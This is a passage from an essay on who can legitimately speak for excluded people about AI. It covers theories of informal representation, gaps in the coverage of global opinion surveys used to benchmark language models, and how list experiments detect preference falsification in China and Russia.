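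A subtler misuse is to build up or keep the capacity for arbitrary interference, the ability to change people's lives without being pressed to consider their views. Rubenstein wants advocates, and everyone around them, to reduce this capacity. If Congress had asked Enough to draft the law and Enough had been too busy, Congolese groups would still have had reason to avoid displeasing it. She reads Kajemba's readiness to work with organisations he disliked as a sign of fear, though his words may not support that reading. In Ghana, by contrast, people argued back through a functioning democracy, and that constrained Oxfam although no Ghanaian had elected it.

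The last misuse Rubenstein describes is the lowball offer, a deal that leaves a weaker partner better off but that the partner accepts only because of past or present injustice. Because such a deal may still help, she asks only for wariness. The problem hardly arises in the minerals case, because nobody offered the Congolese organisations a real partnership. She raises it about Ghana, where Oxfam helped with the funding and so may have had more say over the questions. An Oxfam official there insisted, however, that the partners had worked as equals.

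Displacement is the most useful of these ideas and also the easiest to overstate. It applies only if someone better placed would otherwise have spoken. Kajemba and his colleagues were ready to speak, but without the American campaign Congress might have held no hearings on Congo at all.

### Salkin: what follows once an audience listens?

Salkin (2024) argues in *Speaking for Others* that an audience makes someone a group's representative by treating her words as the group's, believing what she reports about it, relying on those reports, or inviting her to stand in for the group. Merely claiming to be a representative is not enough. When Booker T. Washington spoke in Atlanta in 1895, Georgia's former governor introduced him as "a representative of Negro enterprise and Negro civilization", and presidents later sought his advice on race. Black Americans had not voted on any of this. W. E. B.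 Du Bois thought Washington had conceded far too much, but still acknowledged that he had become Black Americans' recognised spokesman.

People can also become representatives without wanting to. If a woman complains to the city council about her own street, the councillors may treat her as speaking for the neighbourhood. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, calls people like her unwitting or unwilling representatives. They may refuse the duties of the role if it demeans them or burdens them too heavily, unless the group's need for them outweighs those harms.

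Those duties grow with influence, meaning the power to shape what an audience believes about the group. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, divides them in two. "Democracy within" requires the representative to consult the people she speaks for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. "Justice without" requires her to use her influence against their oppression. If the two conflict, democracy within normally takes priority. A campaigner who is sure that a boycott will free people needs a special justification to go ahead if they tell her they do not want it. She also needs their authorization to make concessions in their name.

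People represented by someone they did not choose can make three kinds of complaint. Content complaints are about what the representative said, which may have had bad consequences, misdescribed the group or been insulting in itself. Procedural complaints are about how she acted, for example if she did not consult the group, favoured some members or revealed what they had told her in confidence. Power complaints are about how her position affected theirs. She may have drawn attention to herself, displaced a better spokesperson, conceded something that was not hers to give or wasted a chance to help.

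Congolese miners could make complaints of every kind. The law had bad consequences, its authors consulted too little, and they displaced people who knew more. Enough might deny having represented anyone, but on this account that makes no difference, because Congress treated it as a source on what Congo needed. Congress then bears some of the blame. Salkin holds that an audience may treat someone as a group's spokesperson only if it has reason to think that she knows enough and is willing, and that the group has authorised her or would. Members of Congress could easily have asked Enough whether it met these conditions.

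Her theory also allows the most room for outsiders to speak for a group. An outsider may be the right person to speak when members of the group are excluded from the discussion, would not be believed, would risk serious harm by speaking, or have asked the outsider to speak for them. Many of these conditions apply to stateless people and to critics of authoritarian governments. But the duties need a person to carry them out, which is one difficulty with treating an AI persona of a refugee as a spokesperson.

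### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

In her well-known essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Alcoff argues that who speaks affects what listeners understand and whether they believe it. A privileged person who speaks for a less privileged one can therefore strengthen the hierarchy she means to oppose, because she reinforces her audience's habit of listening to people like her.

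Gayatri Spivak goes further in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), which deals with people so far outside the structures of power that nobody can understand what they say. Her main example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. The colonial version was "white men saving brown women from brown men", and Indian defenders of the custom replied that the women wanted to die. Neither side recorded what the widows thought. Spivak adds the case of Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926 after failing to carry out a political assassination. She waited until she was menstruating to show that she was not hiding an illicit pregnancy, but members of her family still attributed her death to a love affair.

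Bhaduri's story shows that more consultation will not always solve the problem. She left a message, but the people closest to her read it according to what they already believed. An interpreter who takes a questionnaire about AI to a village can misread the answers in the same way.

Neither Alcoff nor Spivak recommends silence. Alcoff thinks people often retreat into speaking only for themselves to avoid criticism, and that doing so leaves existing power unchanged. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whom they will answer to, and what effects their words are likely to have. Spivak holds that intellectuals should not disown their task. Silence also hurts the people concerned, such as a detained dissident whose case foreigners hesitate to describe. Montanaro points out that officials keep making decisions about groups they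 have never heard from, and Salkin calls informal representation a lifeline for people whom elected politicians ignore.

### Speaking for excluded people about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, to last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute also released a poll of 2,000 adults, all in the United States, in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. The ban would affect everyone, including people who are offline and could not have signed.

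For those people, this is surrogate representation in Montanaro's sense, because the institute answers to its donors and supporters. But the signatories made public consent a condition for lifting the ban, which is much more modest than announcing what the public wants. They did not specify whose consent would count, and an American poll cannot substitute for that consent.

Rubenstein's questions are harder to answer here than in the minerals case. A ban could protect poor people from a catastrophe, or it could deprive them of medical advances they need more than Americans do, and nobody can yet measure either effect. The signatories have not written a law, so their power is still small. If a government invites the institute to draft one, the risk of displacement becomes real, and the institute should then ask for people from poorer countries to be included before any text is written. On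 Salkin's view, its duties may start sooner. If a minister cites the poll as evidence of what humanity wants, he makes the institute a spokesman for people it never asked, and it ought to correct him.

Academics can end up speaking for others without campaigning for anything. In Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI, people speak for themselves, and Hadfield and Konya publish scores showing how far its samples differ from the world's population, which is the kind of openness Salkin asks for. But if a developer treats the results as the world's opinion, it makes the researchers representatives of people who had no chance to answer. The researchers therefore have reason to mention those people each time they report results, in the summary as well as the appendix.

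AI companies have the weakest claim to speak for others. A company that tells a regulator what its users in Ghana need has money at stake, and those users cannot remove its managers. It may still be right, and its records of what users ask could contain information no advocate has. The regulator should treat what it says as evidence from an interested party, and ask what Ghanaian organisations say before relying on it. An aid agency speaking for refugees in the camps in Bangladesh deserves more trust, but it too should let refugee-led organisations speak instead where they can.

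## Whom do global opinion surveys miss?

Surveys can avoid depending on a spokesperson by asking people themselves and counting their answers. Two that cover dozens of countries have become the usual check on whether the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, resemble world opinion. The World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981, asks people about religion, family, politics and morals in waves that last several years. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, runs shorter international surveys.

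### How the two surveys became the yardstick

In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic combined questions from both surveys in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. For each multiple-choice question, it gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each answer. A researcher can ask a model the same question, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and see which country's percentages are closest.

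Newer work often takes its data directly from the World Values Survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses 144 opinion questions from the latest completed wave to compare the answers of models up to OpenAI's GPT-5 with those of people in 66 countries and territories. A model scores 1 if its answer percentages match a country's exactly, and less the further they would have to shift along the answer scale to match. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. Pew's data now tends to serve as a second test. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on World Values Survey results and then tests them on the Pew part of GlobalOpinionQA.

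Liu and colleagues chose the World Values Survey because it asks more than 1,000 people in each country the same questions about values. Their average weights every country equally, so Andorra, with about 80,000 people, counts as much as India. Each country's score also depends on who was surveyed there. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Myanmar. The Myanmar score is based on the answers of about 1,200 adults in early 2020, and the survey team's sampling method excluded millions of others.

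### How Myanmar became 1,200 people

The World Values Survey aims to cover all adults who have lived in a private household in the surveyed country for the past six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. But the local research company's sampling plan for Myanmar, set out in IRL Myanmar's *World Values Survey* (2019), included only Myanmar nationals and so excluded stateless people. It also left out Kachin, Kayah and Chin states, partly because of fighting and partly to save time and money, since few people live there. The plan included five interview sites in Rakhine, the home of the Rohingya. But war disrupted the fieldwork there, and the company switched to another region, according to the World Values Survey's *Wave 7* technical report on Myanmar.

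According to the technical report, the areas covered hold 91% of the country's population. That figure is somewhat high, because the company took its totals from the 2014 census. The census counted 50.3 million people but missed an estimated 1.1 million in Rakhine, most of them Rohingya whom officials would not record under that name.

The survey could also miss people in the areas it covered. In the countryside, the team sampled village tracts, which are clusters of villages, and interviewed only in the main village of each. Myanmar has about 71,000 villages in 13,000 tracts, so roughly four in five villages had almost no chance of selection, though these are presumably the smaller ones. Guests, boarders and workers who came home less than once a week did not count as household members.

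Coverage error arises when part of a population has no chance of entering a sample. Few survey organizations quantify it, but Gallup's *Myanmar 2024 Methodology* (2025) estimates that a mobile phone survey could not reach about 20% of its target population.

### Missing countries and regions

The seventh and latest completed wave of the World Values Survey has 97,220 respondents, according to its *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024). It did not cover the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, South Africa, Sudan, Uganda, Algeria or Afghanistan, which together have more than 400 million people. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, but only eight African countries took part. Ghana was not among them, so the farmer in northern Ghana who has no phone and cannot read could not have been selected.

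France, Italy, Spain and Poland are missing too, but that matters less because the European Values Study, a sister project, covers them with many of the same questions. The two organizations publish a joint file of 92 countries and territories, which a model developer can use to fill most of the gaps in Europe but hardly any in Africa.

The World Values Survey (2020) claims to cover nearly 95% of the world's population, while *WVS World Values Survey*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, puts the figure at almost 90%. Both figures count the full population of every country that has taken part since 1981, even if it took part only once, decades ago. They therefore include people the survey did not reach, such as prisoners and residents of regions that interviewers skipped. An eighth wave began in 2024 and will close some gaps. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*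 describes that wave's fieldwork in South Africa.

Pew covers fewer countries. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Cooperman, 2026) reports answers from 25 countries, not including China. A 2013 Pew survey covered 39, which may be why *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) still used it as a reference.

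Surveys miss some regions for reasons unrelated to war. The World Values Survey team in South Korea skipped Jeju Island because less than 1% of the population lives there, and the omission probably changed the national results very little. In Lebanon, the survey's team worked from a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing 8% were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security zone in the south, where many Lebanese Shia live, so these households may well have differed from the rest in religion and politics.

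### Camps, institutions and non-citizens

The World Values Survey covers only people in private households, so everywhere it leaves out prisoners, soldiers in barracks and long-term hospital patients. Whether displaced people live in private households is less clear, since a family in a camp may have its own shelter and cooking pot. The Arab Barometer (2024), a survey of the Middle East and North Africa, explicitly excluded displaced people in Iraq, along with anyone living in a destroyed or unfinished house and the whole of Duhok, the governorate with most of Iraq's remaining camps.

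The World Values Survey's rules include non-citizens, but national teams differ in how far they follow them. The team in Russia included migrants and temporary residents. The team in New Zealand drew names from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents, so it could not select workers on temporary visas. In Lebanon, which has more refugees per head than almost any other country, the Arab Barometer interviewed only citizens, so its results leave out Palestinians who were born there and have never lived anywhere else.

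Surveying only citizens makes sense for a study of how people will vote, which is close to the original purpose of many of these surveys. There is less reason to exclude noncitizens from a study of what people want from an AI system, since refugees and migrant workers use it too.

### The 15% rule

Each national team in the World Values Survey must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15% of the population. Because the threshold is a share, it can exclude far more people in a large country than in a small one. A language needs about half a million speakers to qualify in Mongolia and more than 200 million in India. Hindi is the only Indian language that qualifies, so a team could follow the rule without translating the questionnaire into Bengali, Marathi or Telugu, each of which had more than 80 million native speakers in India's 2011 census.

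Teams may do more than the rule requires. Liu and colleagues counted over 50 translations across all countries in the latest wave. But in Myanmar the team translated the questionnaire only into Burmese, although roughly a third of the population belongs to ethnic minorities, many of whom grow up speaking another language. Some of them will have answered in Burmese as a second language, and others will have refused, in which case the interviewer moved on to another household.

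### People who give no answer

Some people who get through all these stages still say "don't know" to half the questions. The questions may make no sense to them, or they may be afraid to answer. Researchers who test language models usually remove such replies. Cao and colleagues, for example, dropped refusals on the grounds that there were few of them.

Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with zero on questions scored from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). They intended to keep non-answers from affecting the averages, but if they included the zeros, as their description suggests, each non-answer lowered the average. For example, if four fifths of a country's respondents average 5 on divorce and the rest say they don't know, the country's average would be 4, making the country look stricter than it is.

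### The Global Representativeness Index

Hadfield and Konya score such gaps with their Global Representativeness Index (GRI), published in February 2026, which compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ|p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is group i's share of the sample, q_i is its share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, whether the group is overrepresented or underrepresented. Halving the sum corrects for counting each misplaced interview twice, as an excess in one group and a shortfall in another.

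Suppose half the people in a country live in cities, 40% in villages and 10% in refugee camps. A survey team interviews 800 city residents, 200 villagers and nobody in the camps.

| Group | Population share (q) | Sample share (p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Villagers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Camp residents | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and half of that is 0.30, so the GRI is 0.70. To match the population, the team would have to replace 30% of its interviews with interviews in the other two groups.

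Hadfield and Konya's most demanding version divides the world's population into 2,699 groups by country, gender and age. They applied it to Global Dialogues, which recruits participants through the online research platform Prolific, and the seven waves scored an average of 0.34. A sample of 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 groups in the right proportions, so even a perfectly allocated one could score only 0.79. Global Dialogues achieved a little under half of that.

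The World Values Survey did worse, with an average of 0.20 over its seven waves. Hadfield and Konya attribute this to its smaller number of countries, about 40 per wave compared with about 59 for Global Dialogues. The size of the national samples must also play a part. The World Values Survey asks most countries for the equivalent of 1,000 to 1,200 random interviews and the very largest for at least 1,500. India and China have over a third of the world's people, but two samples of 1,500 would make up only about 3% of the latest wave. This design is sensible for comparing countries, but it guarantees a low score for representing the world's population.

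### Why the lower score comes with the larger effective sample

Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. In the invented country, counting each villager's answer 3.2 times as much as a city resident's would restore the proper balance between the two groups. But the estimate would then depend heavily on 200 villagers, and a few unusual ones could shift it. Researchers measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give equally precise results.

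Hadfield and Konya calculate the effective sample size by dividing the number of respondents by the design effect, which is the sum of q²/p over all groups with at least one respondent, where q is a group's share of the population and p is its share of the sample. Without the camps, city residents make up 5/9 of the population and villagers 4/9, so the design effect is (5/9)²/0.8 + (4/9)²/0.2, or about 1.37. Dividing 1,000 by 1.37 gives an effective sample of 728.

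For country, gender and age, the average design effect is 3.04 in Global Dialogues and 2.71 in the World Values Survey, so weighting reduces the effective sample by a similar factor in both. The surveys differ much more in size, with about 1,075 interviews per wave in Global Dialogues and 57,600 in the World Values Survey. After a further deduction for respondents who could not be matched to a group in the population tables, the effective samples are 189 and 5,695. The Global Dialogues sample resembles the world's population more closely, but the World Values Survey gives much more precise estimates for the groups it reached.

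Global Dialogues is even less representative by urban and rural residence within countries. The design effect on this measure is 11.4 and the effective sample is only about 96, because a few rural participants represent a very large number of rural people.

### Why weighting cannot repair an empty group

The survey team in the invented country cannot calculate a weight for the camp residents, because it would have to divide their share of the population, 0.10, by their share of the sample, which is zero. If 60% of the city residents and villagers, correctly weighted, want AI systems to give medical advice, the figure for the whole country could be anywhere from 54%, if nobody in the camps agrees, to 64%, if everybody does. Interviewing another 10,000 people in the cities and villages would not narrow that range. The team could assume that camp residents think like villagers and use the villagers'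 answers for both groups, but then it would be reporting its own assumption as the camp residents' opinion.

The effective sample size does not reflect this omission, because the formula skips empty groups. A team can even get a larger effective sample by leaving people out. If the team replaced one of its 200 villagers with one camp resident, that person would have to represent a tenth of the country. The design effect would rise to about 11 and the effective sample would fall from 728 to 90, while the GRI stayed at 0.70. The World Values Survey's effective sample of 5,695 likewise does not account for people in countries that a wave left out, such as Congo in the latest one.

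### Who can be missing from a perfect sample

The index covers only country, sex, age, religion and urban or rural residence, so even a perfect score gives no information about legal status, literacy or internet access. A survey could replace a stateless woman of thirty in Bangkok with a Thai citizen of the same sex, age and religion from the same city, or a villager who cannot read with a literate neighbour who matches on those traits, without changing its score.

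Researchers can add any characteristic for which they have population figures, though each addition multiplies the number of groups and makes a high score harder to reach. Adding literacy would be feasible in many countries, but adding statelessness would be much harder because the official figures are so incomplete. The existing benchmarks are also ageing, and the one for religion dates from 2010.

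### The case for using the surveys anyway

Only global opinion surveys let a researcher compare answers to the same question in Iran, Nigeria, Peru and Vietnam, and then look up what people in many of the same countries said ten years earlier. The World Values Survey has questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. The survey publishes its data for free, along with the technical reports that reveal most of the omissions described here. AI companies publish far less about whose writing went into their training data.

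The World Values Survey also has an advantage over online surveys that the index cannot measure. In most countries, an interviewer visits people at home and reads the questions aloud, so people who are offline or illiterate can take part. For those two groups, the World Values Survey is a better source than the online survey, even though it scores lower on the index (0.20 versus 0.34).

Regional surveys could fill some of the remaining gaps. The latest round of Afrobarometer that Hadfield and Konya examined covered 53,444 people in 39 countries, including Ghana, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa. Measured against the population of those countries alone, it scored 0.53, with an effective sample of 16,152. Afrobarometer interviews only citizens, and it has its own questionnaire, so a model tester could not simply merge its results with those of the World Values Survey. But a developer could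 use it today to compare a model's answers with opinion in Ghana, and would learn more from it than from an average over 66 other places.

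## Can the views of people under authoritarian rule be known?

A survey may not reveal what people under authoritarian rule think, because they may be afraid to say it. In July 2020 Harvard's Ash Center published results from surveys of more than 31,000 Chinese citizens between 2003 and 2016, which suggested that people in China were happier with their government than ever. The same month the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) feared its people's honest opinions "more than any foe", as The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government* recounts. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) notes that the Harvard survey now appears routinely in CCP propaganda.

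If the ratings are accurate, they give a government like China's some basis for saying that it speaks for its people at an AI summit, but they show little if people cannot answer honestly. Even sincere approval would not be authorization, since someone can be grateful to a government for new railways without authorizing it to speak for her on AI. Approval also would not make a country one of Rawls's decent peoples, whose officials must give dissenters a serious reply. But it would be evidence of what people think, and an interpreter of humanity's interests needs to know how much weight to give it.

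### Preference falsification

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views because the real ones are unsafe or unwelcome. An adaptive preference, by contrast, is sincere. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in the 1980s and used it to explain why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprise almost everyone at the time. In his model, people are more willing to criticize a government when they see others doing it, and how many others it takes varies from person to person.

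Ten people might all dislike their government but differ in how many others must criticize it before they will. The first will speak up whatever happens. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, so a pollster who interviews all ten finds 90% approval. If the second person then becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other critic, she speaks, which brings in the third, then the fourth, and soon all ten are criticizing the government, though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

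### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people express a risky opinion without revealing it individually. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like tea in the morning", "I would rather live by the sea than in the mountains" and "I enjoy football". The treatment group sees the same three plus "I support the president". Everyone says how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, who answer as follows:

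| Number of statements agreed with | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 60 |
| 1 | 450 | 260 |
| 2 | 350 | 430 |
| 3 | 50 | 220 |
| 4 | – | 30 |
| Average | 1.30 | 1.90 |

Apart from chance, only the extra statement can explain the difference between the averages, so a difference of 1.90 − 1.30 = 0.60 implies that 60% support the president. If 85% say they support him when an interviewer asks directly, an estimated 25% of respondents are concealing that they don't.

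The method does not protect the 60 people in the treatment group who agreed with none of the statements, because their answer reveals that they do not support the president. A frightened person in that position might say "one" instead. Researchers try to choose the harmless statements so that few people will reject all of them.

List experiments are also imprecise, because people's views on the other items on the list, such as tea and football, add noise. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) estimates that they typically need about 14 times as many respondents as direct questions to be equally precise. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is likely to get closer to the truth only if the direct question is wrong by more than 5.6 percentage points, according to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

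### China

Carter and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and a similar number in November, with quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% that the government worked for the people, and 86% that China's system of government was better than any other they could think of. The list estimates were 65 to 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government and just over 50% for the system.

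The answers about protest differed even more. In June, 64% said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8% of those, or about 5% of the whole sample, gave fear of the consequences as their reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents were staying away out of fear.

Fear also changed which groups looked loyal. In the direct answers, ethnic minorities appeared more supportive of Xi than the Han majority did. In the list experiments, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. An interpreter who trusted the direct answers would therefore have reported that minorities, who had the most to fear, were the most supportive.

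Social desirability bias can also distort explanations of support. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared a direct question from a 2014 national survey with a list experiment from another national survey in 2015. The direct answers suggested that expanding social welfare had made people trust local officials more. In the list experiment, the link disappeared or turned negative.

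Other list experiments in China found less concealment. Wenfang Tang included one in the World Values Survey and found no concealment. Carter and colleagues object that outsiders could check some of his harmless statements, and that people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count on their fingers. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang found concealment of 5 to 14 percentage points. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found bias on all four of their measures, but their online sample was younger, richer and more urban than the country's population.

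Excluding Tang's, the studies listed in Hickel's *Support for government in China* found 62% to 77% support for, or trust in, the national leadership. That is a clear majority, but hundreds of millions of people do not share the view their government attributes to them.

### Russia and the Castro problem

In January 2015 Timothy Frye and colleagues had interviewers ask about 1,600 Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Half saw three names and the other half saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and the difference implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. *Is Putin's popularity real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that fear was inflating his ratings.

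When the researchers repeated the list experiment in 2020 and 2021, its estimates of support for Putin were 9 to 23 points below those from direct questions. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84% supported Putin when asked directly and 63% in the list experiment. These gaps do not necessarily mean that Russians had become much more afraid.

But the team also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with someone Russians could safely dislike. In March 2021, 56% supported Fidel Castro when asked directly, but only 34% did in the list experiment. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, was also 22 points lower in the list experiment. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to artificial deflation, a tendency to count too few items as a list gets longer, whatever is on it.

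Supporting Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested, was riskier than supporting Putin. The list estimates of Navalny's support were close to his direct ratings of 20 to 22%. If those estimates were also too low, his real support was higher than either method showed. Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. They also accept that the error might vary between politicians, in which case their lists could not measure anyone's support.

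This makes other results harder to interpret. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online during the invasion. In their summary, *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, 68% supported the war when asked directly and 53% in the list experiment. That 15-point gap is close to Castro's 14-point gap in June 2022. The comparison is rough because Frye's interviews were face to face and another online experiment in Russia seems to have had the opposite error.

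The same doubt applies to the Chinese figures. Carter and colleagues call their estimates an upper limit on support, because people who fear online surveillance may hide their views even in a list experiment. Their article describes corrections for respondents who agree with everything or nothing, but no placebo list. If their respondents also undercounted, true support could be higher than they estimate.

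### Evidence from many countries

Blair and colleagues pooled 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments and leaders. On average, measured support was 14.2 points higher with direct questions than with list experiments, but half of such gaps would be expected to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points. An interpreter therefore cannot simply subtract 14 points from a dictator's approval rating. If respondents miscounted in these list experiments, as they did when asked about Castro, part of the average gap reflects those errors rather than concealment.

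In *Autocratic trust bias*, Tannenberg studied fear without using list experiments. He compared Afrobarometer respondents who believed the government had commissioned the survey with those who thought it was independent, using data from more than 140,000 people in 36 African countries. The two groups answered questions about citizens and the state differently in more autocratic countries but not in more democratic ones. They answered harmless, apolitical questions alike everywhere. The published version, *The autocratic bias* (2022), extends the data to more than 228,000 people in 37 countries.

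This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask people in such countries about AI. A mother can probably say honestly whether she would trust an AI system to diagnose her child. She may not be honest about whether the system should criticize the president or help the police recognize faces. An interpreter should report those answers separately, with a warning.

Another approach is to count the people who refuse to answer or say "don't know". An index built this way from the World Values Survey shows little sign of self-censorship in most authoritarian countries, though a good deal in China. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* objects that fear may push people to give the approved answer instead of staying silent. The Chinese studies that Li, Lü and colleagues review support this objection. Richer and better-educated people in China seldom refuse to answer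 but more often falsify their answers, while poorer people refuse more, perhaps because the questions confuse them. Researchers also have to decide which questions are sensitive, and *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) points out that they usually rely on their own untested judgement.

Some people have no hidden opinion to find. According to the Atlantic Council, pollsters in Russia describe a large conformist group whose answers on whether to continue the war follow whatever they think the Kremlin wants at the time. Others are sincere but misinformed. Yeung argues in *Overestimation of the Level of Democracy Among Citizens in Nondemocracies* that control of the media leads people to believe their country is more democratic than it is. Even a perfect list experiment would accurately record a belief that the government had partly created.

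### What governments do to the surveys

The harshest governments allow no independent surveys, and the World Values Survey has never covered North Korea. In China, rules from 2004 require foreign organizations to conduct surveys through licensed Chinese organizations and to get approval for social surveys. Officials can therefore object to a question before anyone is asked it. Political surveys continue there, although the China Leadership Monitor describes a more restrictive research climate under Xi.

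Russia offers the best-documented case of a government punishing a pollster. On 5 September 2016, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election, the Justice Ministry put the Levada Center, which carried out Frye's surveys, on its register of "foreign agents" (The Moscow Times, *One Answer Too Many*, 2016). A Moscow court upheld the decision the following March (The Moscow Times, *Russian Independent Pollster's Status as a 'Foreign Agent' Is Final*, 2017). The label brings extra police scrutiny, but the damage to trust may be worse. In *The Kremlin blamed our work when it declared Russia's most respected polling*, Jane Zavisca and a co-author explain that Russians hear "foreign agent" as "spy". The two expected the label to put Levada out of business, but it was still publishing polls in 2026.

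Commercial platforms can themselves censor survey questions. Chapkovski surveyed almost 4,000 Russians through the crowdsourcing site Toloka in December 2022, with subtle references to the war. He told the German science news service idw that he was among the last to collect such data before Toloka began filtering out political questions.

State pollsters can also withhold results that embarrass the government. In June 2026 VCIOM, Russia's state-owned polling agency, stopped publishing its "open" trust rating for Putin after it fell to its lowest level since the full-scale invasion began. It kept publishing a "closed" version, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian State Pollster Halts Publication of Putin's Open Trust Ratings*. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government project, but it was citing The Moscow Times. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Putin's Approval Rating Was Falling. Then His Pollsters Changed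 Methodology* alleges that VCIOM also began interviewing people at home during working hours, which would reach more older people and others who depend on the state. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of Putin, so that claim needs other support.

Fear also affects who takes part in surveys. Postsocialism's *Total Recall* (2026) reports that 26% of respondents in one Levada survey said they were afraid to answer political questions, a figure that excludes people too frightened to take part. The cooperation rate in the Levada surveys that Frye and colleagues used between 2020 and 2022 was only 43 to 54%.

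The mix of respondents may have changed since the invasion. Shortly before it, about 40% of Levada's respondents said they had voted for the ruling party in 2021, and afterwards more than half said so. Re:Russia thinks loyal citizens had probably become more willing than others to answer, though some people may have claimed a vote they never cast. List experiments cannot correct for a change in who responds, because they only protect people who have agreed to an interview.

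### Exiles, leaks and online speech

Exiles can usually speak more freely than people at home, though many have relatives whom the government could punish. They are also an unusual group, since they had both a reason to leave and the means. Most North Koreans who have reached South Korea are women from provinces near the Chinese border. Exiles' knowledge also goes out of date, and some want something from their listeners. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball told German officials about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. He later said he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

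Exiles are most informative when they say something one would not expect from their experience. In the early 1950s, Harvard researchers interviewed hundreds of refugees from the Soviet Union, most of whom had good reason to hate it. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer reported in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959) that many still approved of the country's free schooling and health care. That finding is more convincing than any measure of the same group's opposition to Stalin would be.

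Leaked data can show what a government knows but does not publish. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin uses secret polling network to track war support and Putin approval*, citing the Russian outlet Verstka, describes secret surveys by the Federal Protective Service, the agency that guards Russia's leaders. When people refuse to answer, the agency can adjust its samples using census records and the registered owners of phone numbers. But respondents who suspect the state is calling have even more reason to conceal their views. The person who leaks the results chooses which to release, and outsiders can seldom check how the pollsters worded the questions. Anonymous web polls avoid the state's interviewers, but nobody knows who answered them or how many times.

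Online speech is plentiful, but censorship distorts it in ways that are easy to misjudge. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of officials but removed posts that might bring people together to protest. They later estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. A researcher who counts posts will therefore see some real grievances, miss many of the most determined opponents and mistake some officials for ordinary citizens.

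What people search for in private may be no more honest than what they post, because some searches are illegal too. In 2025 Russia banned online searches for "extremist" content, a label that its laws and courts apply to a wide range of opposition views, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026).

### State media in the training data of language models

Developers train language models on web text shaped by censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this as one reason for filtering Russian text out of a model's training data. In 2023 Russia widened its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", effectively making it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position, so Russian web pages on the subject are likely to express only that position. Filtering can remove propaganda from the training data, but it can't add the views that people were afraid to publish.

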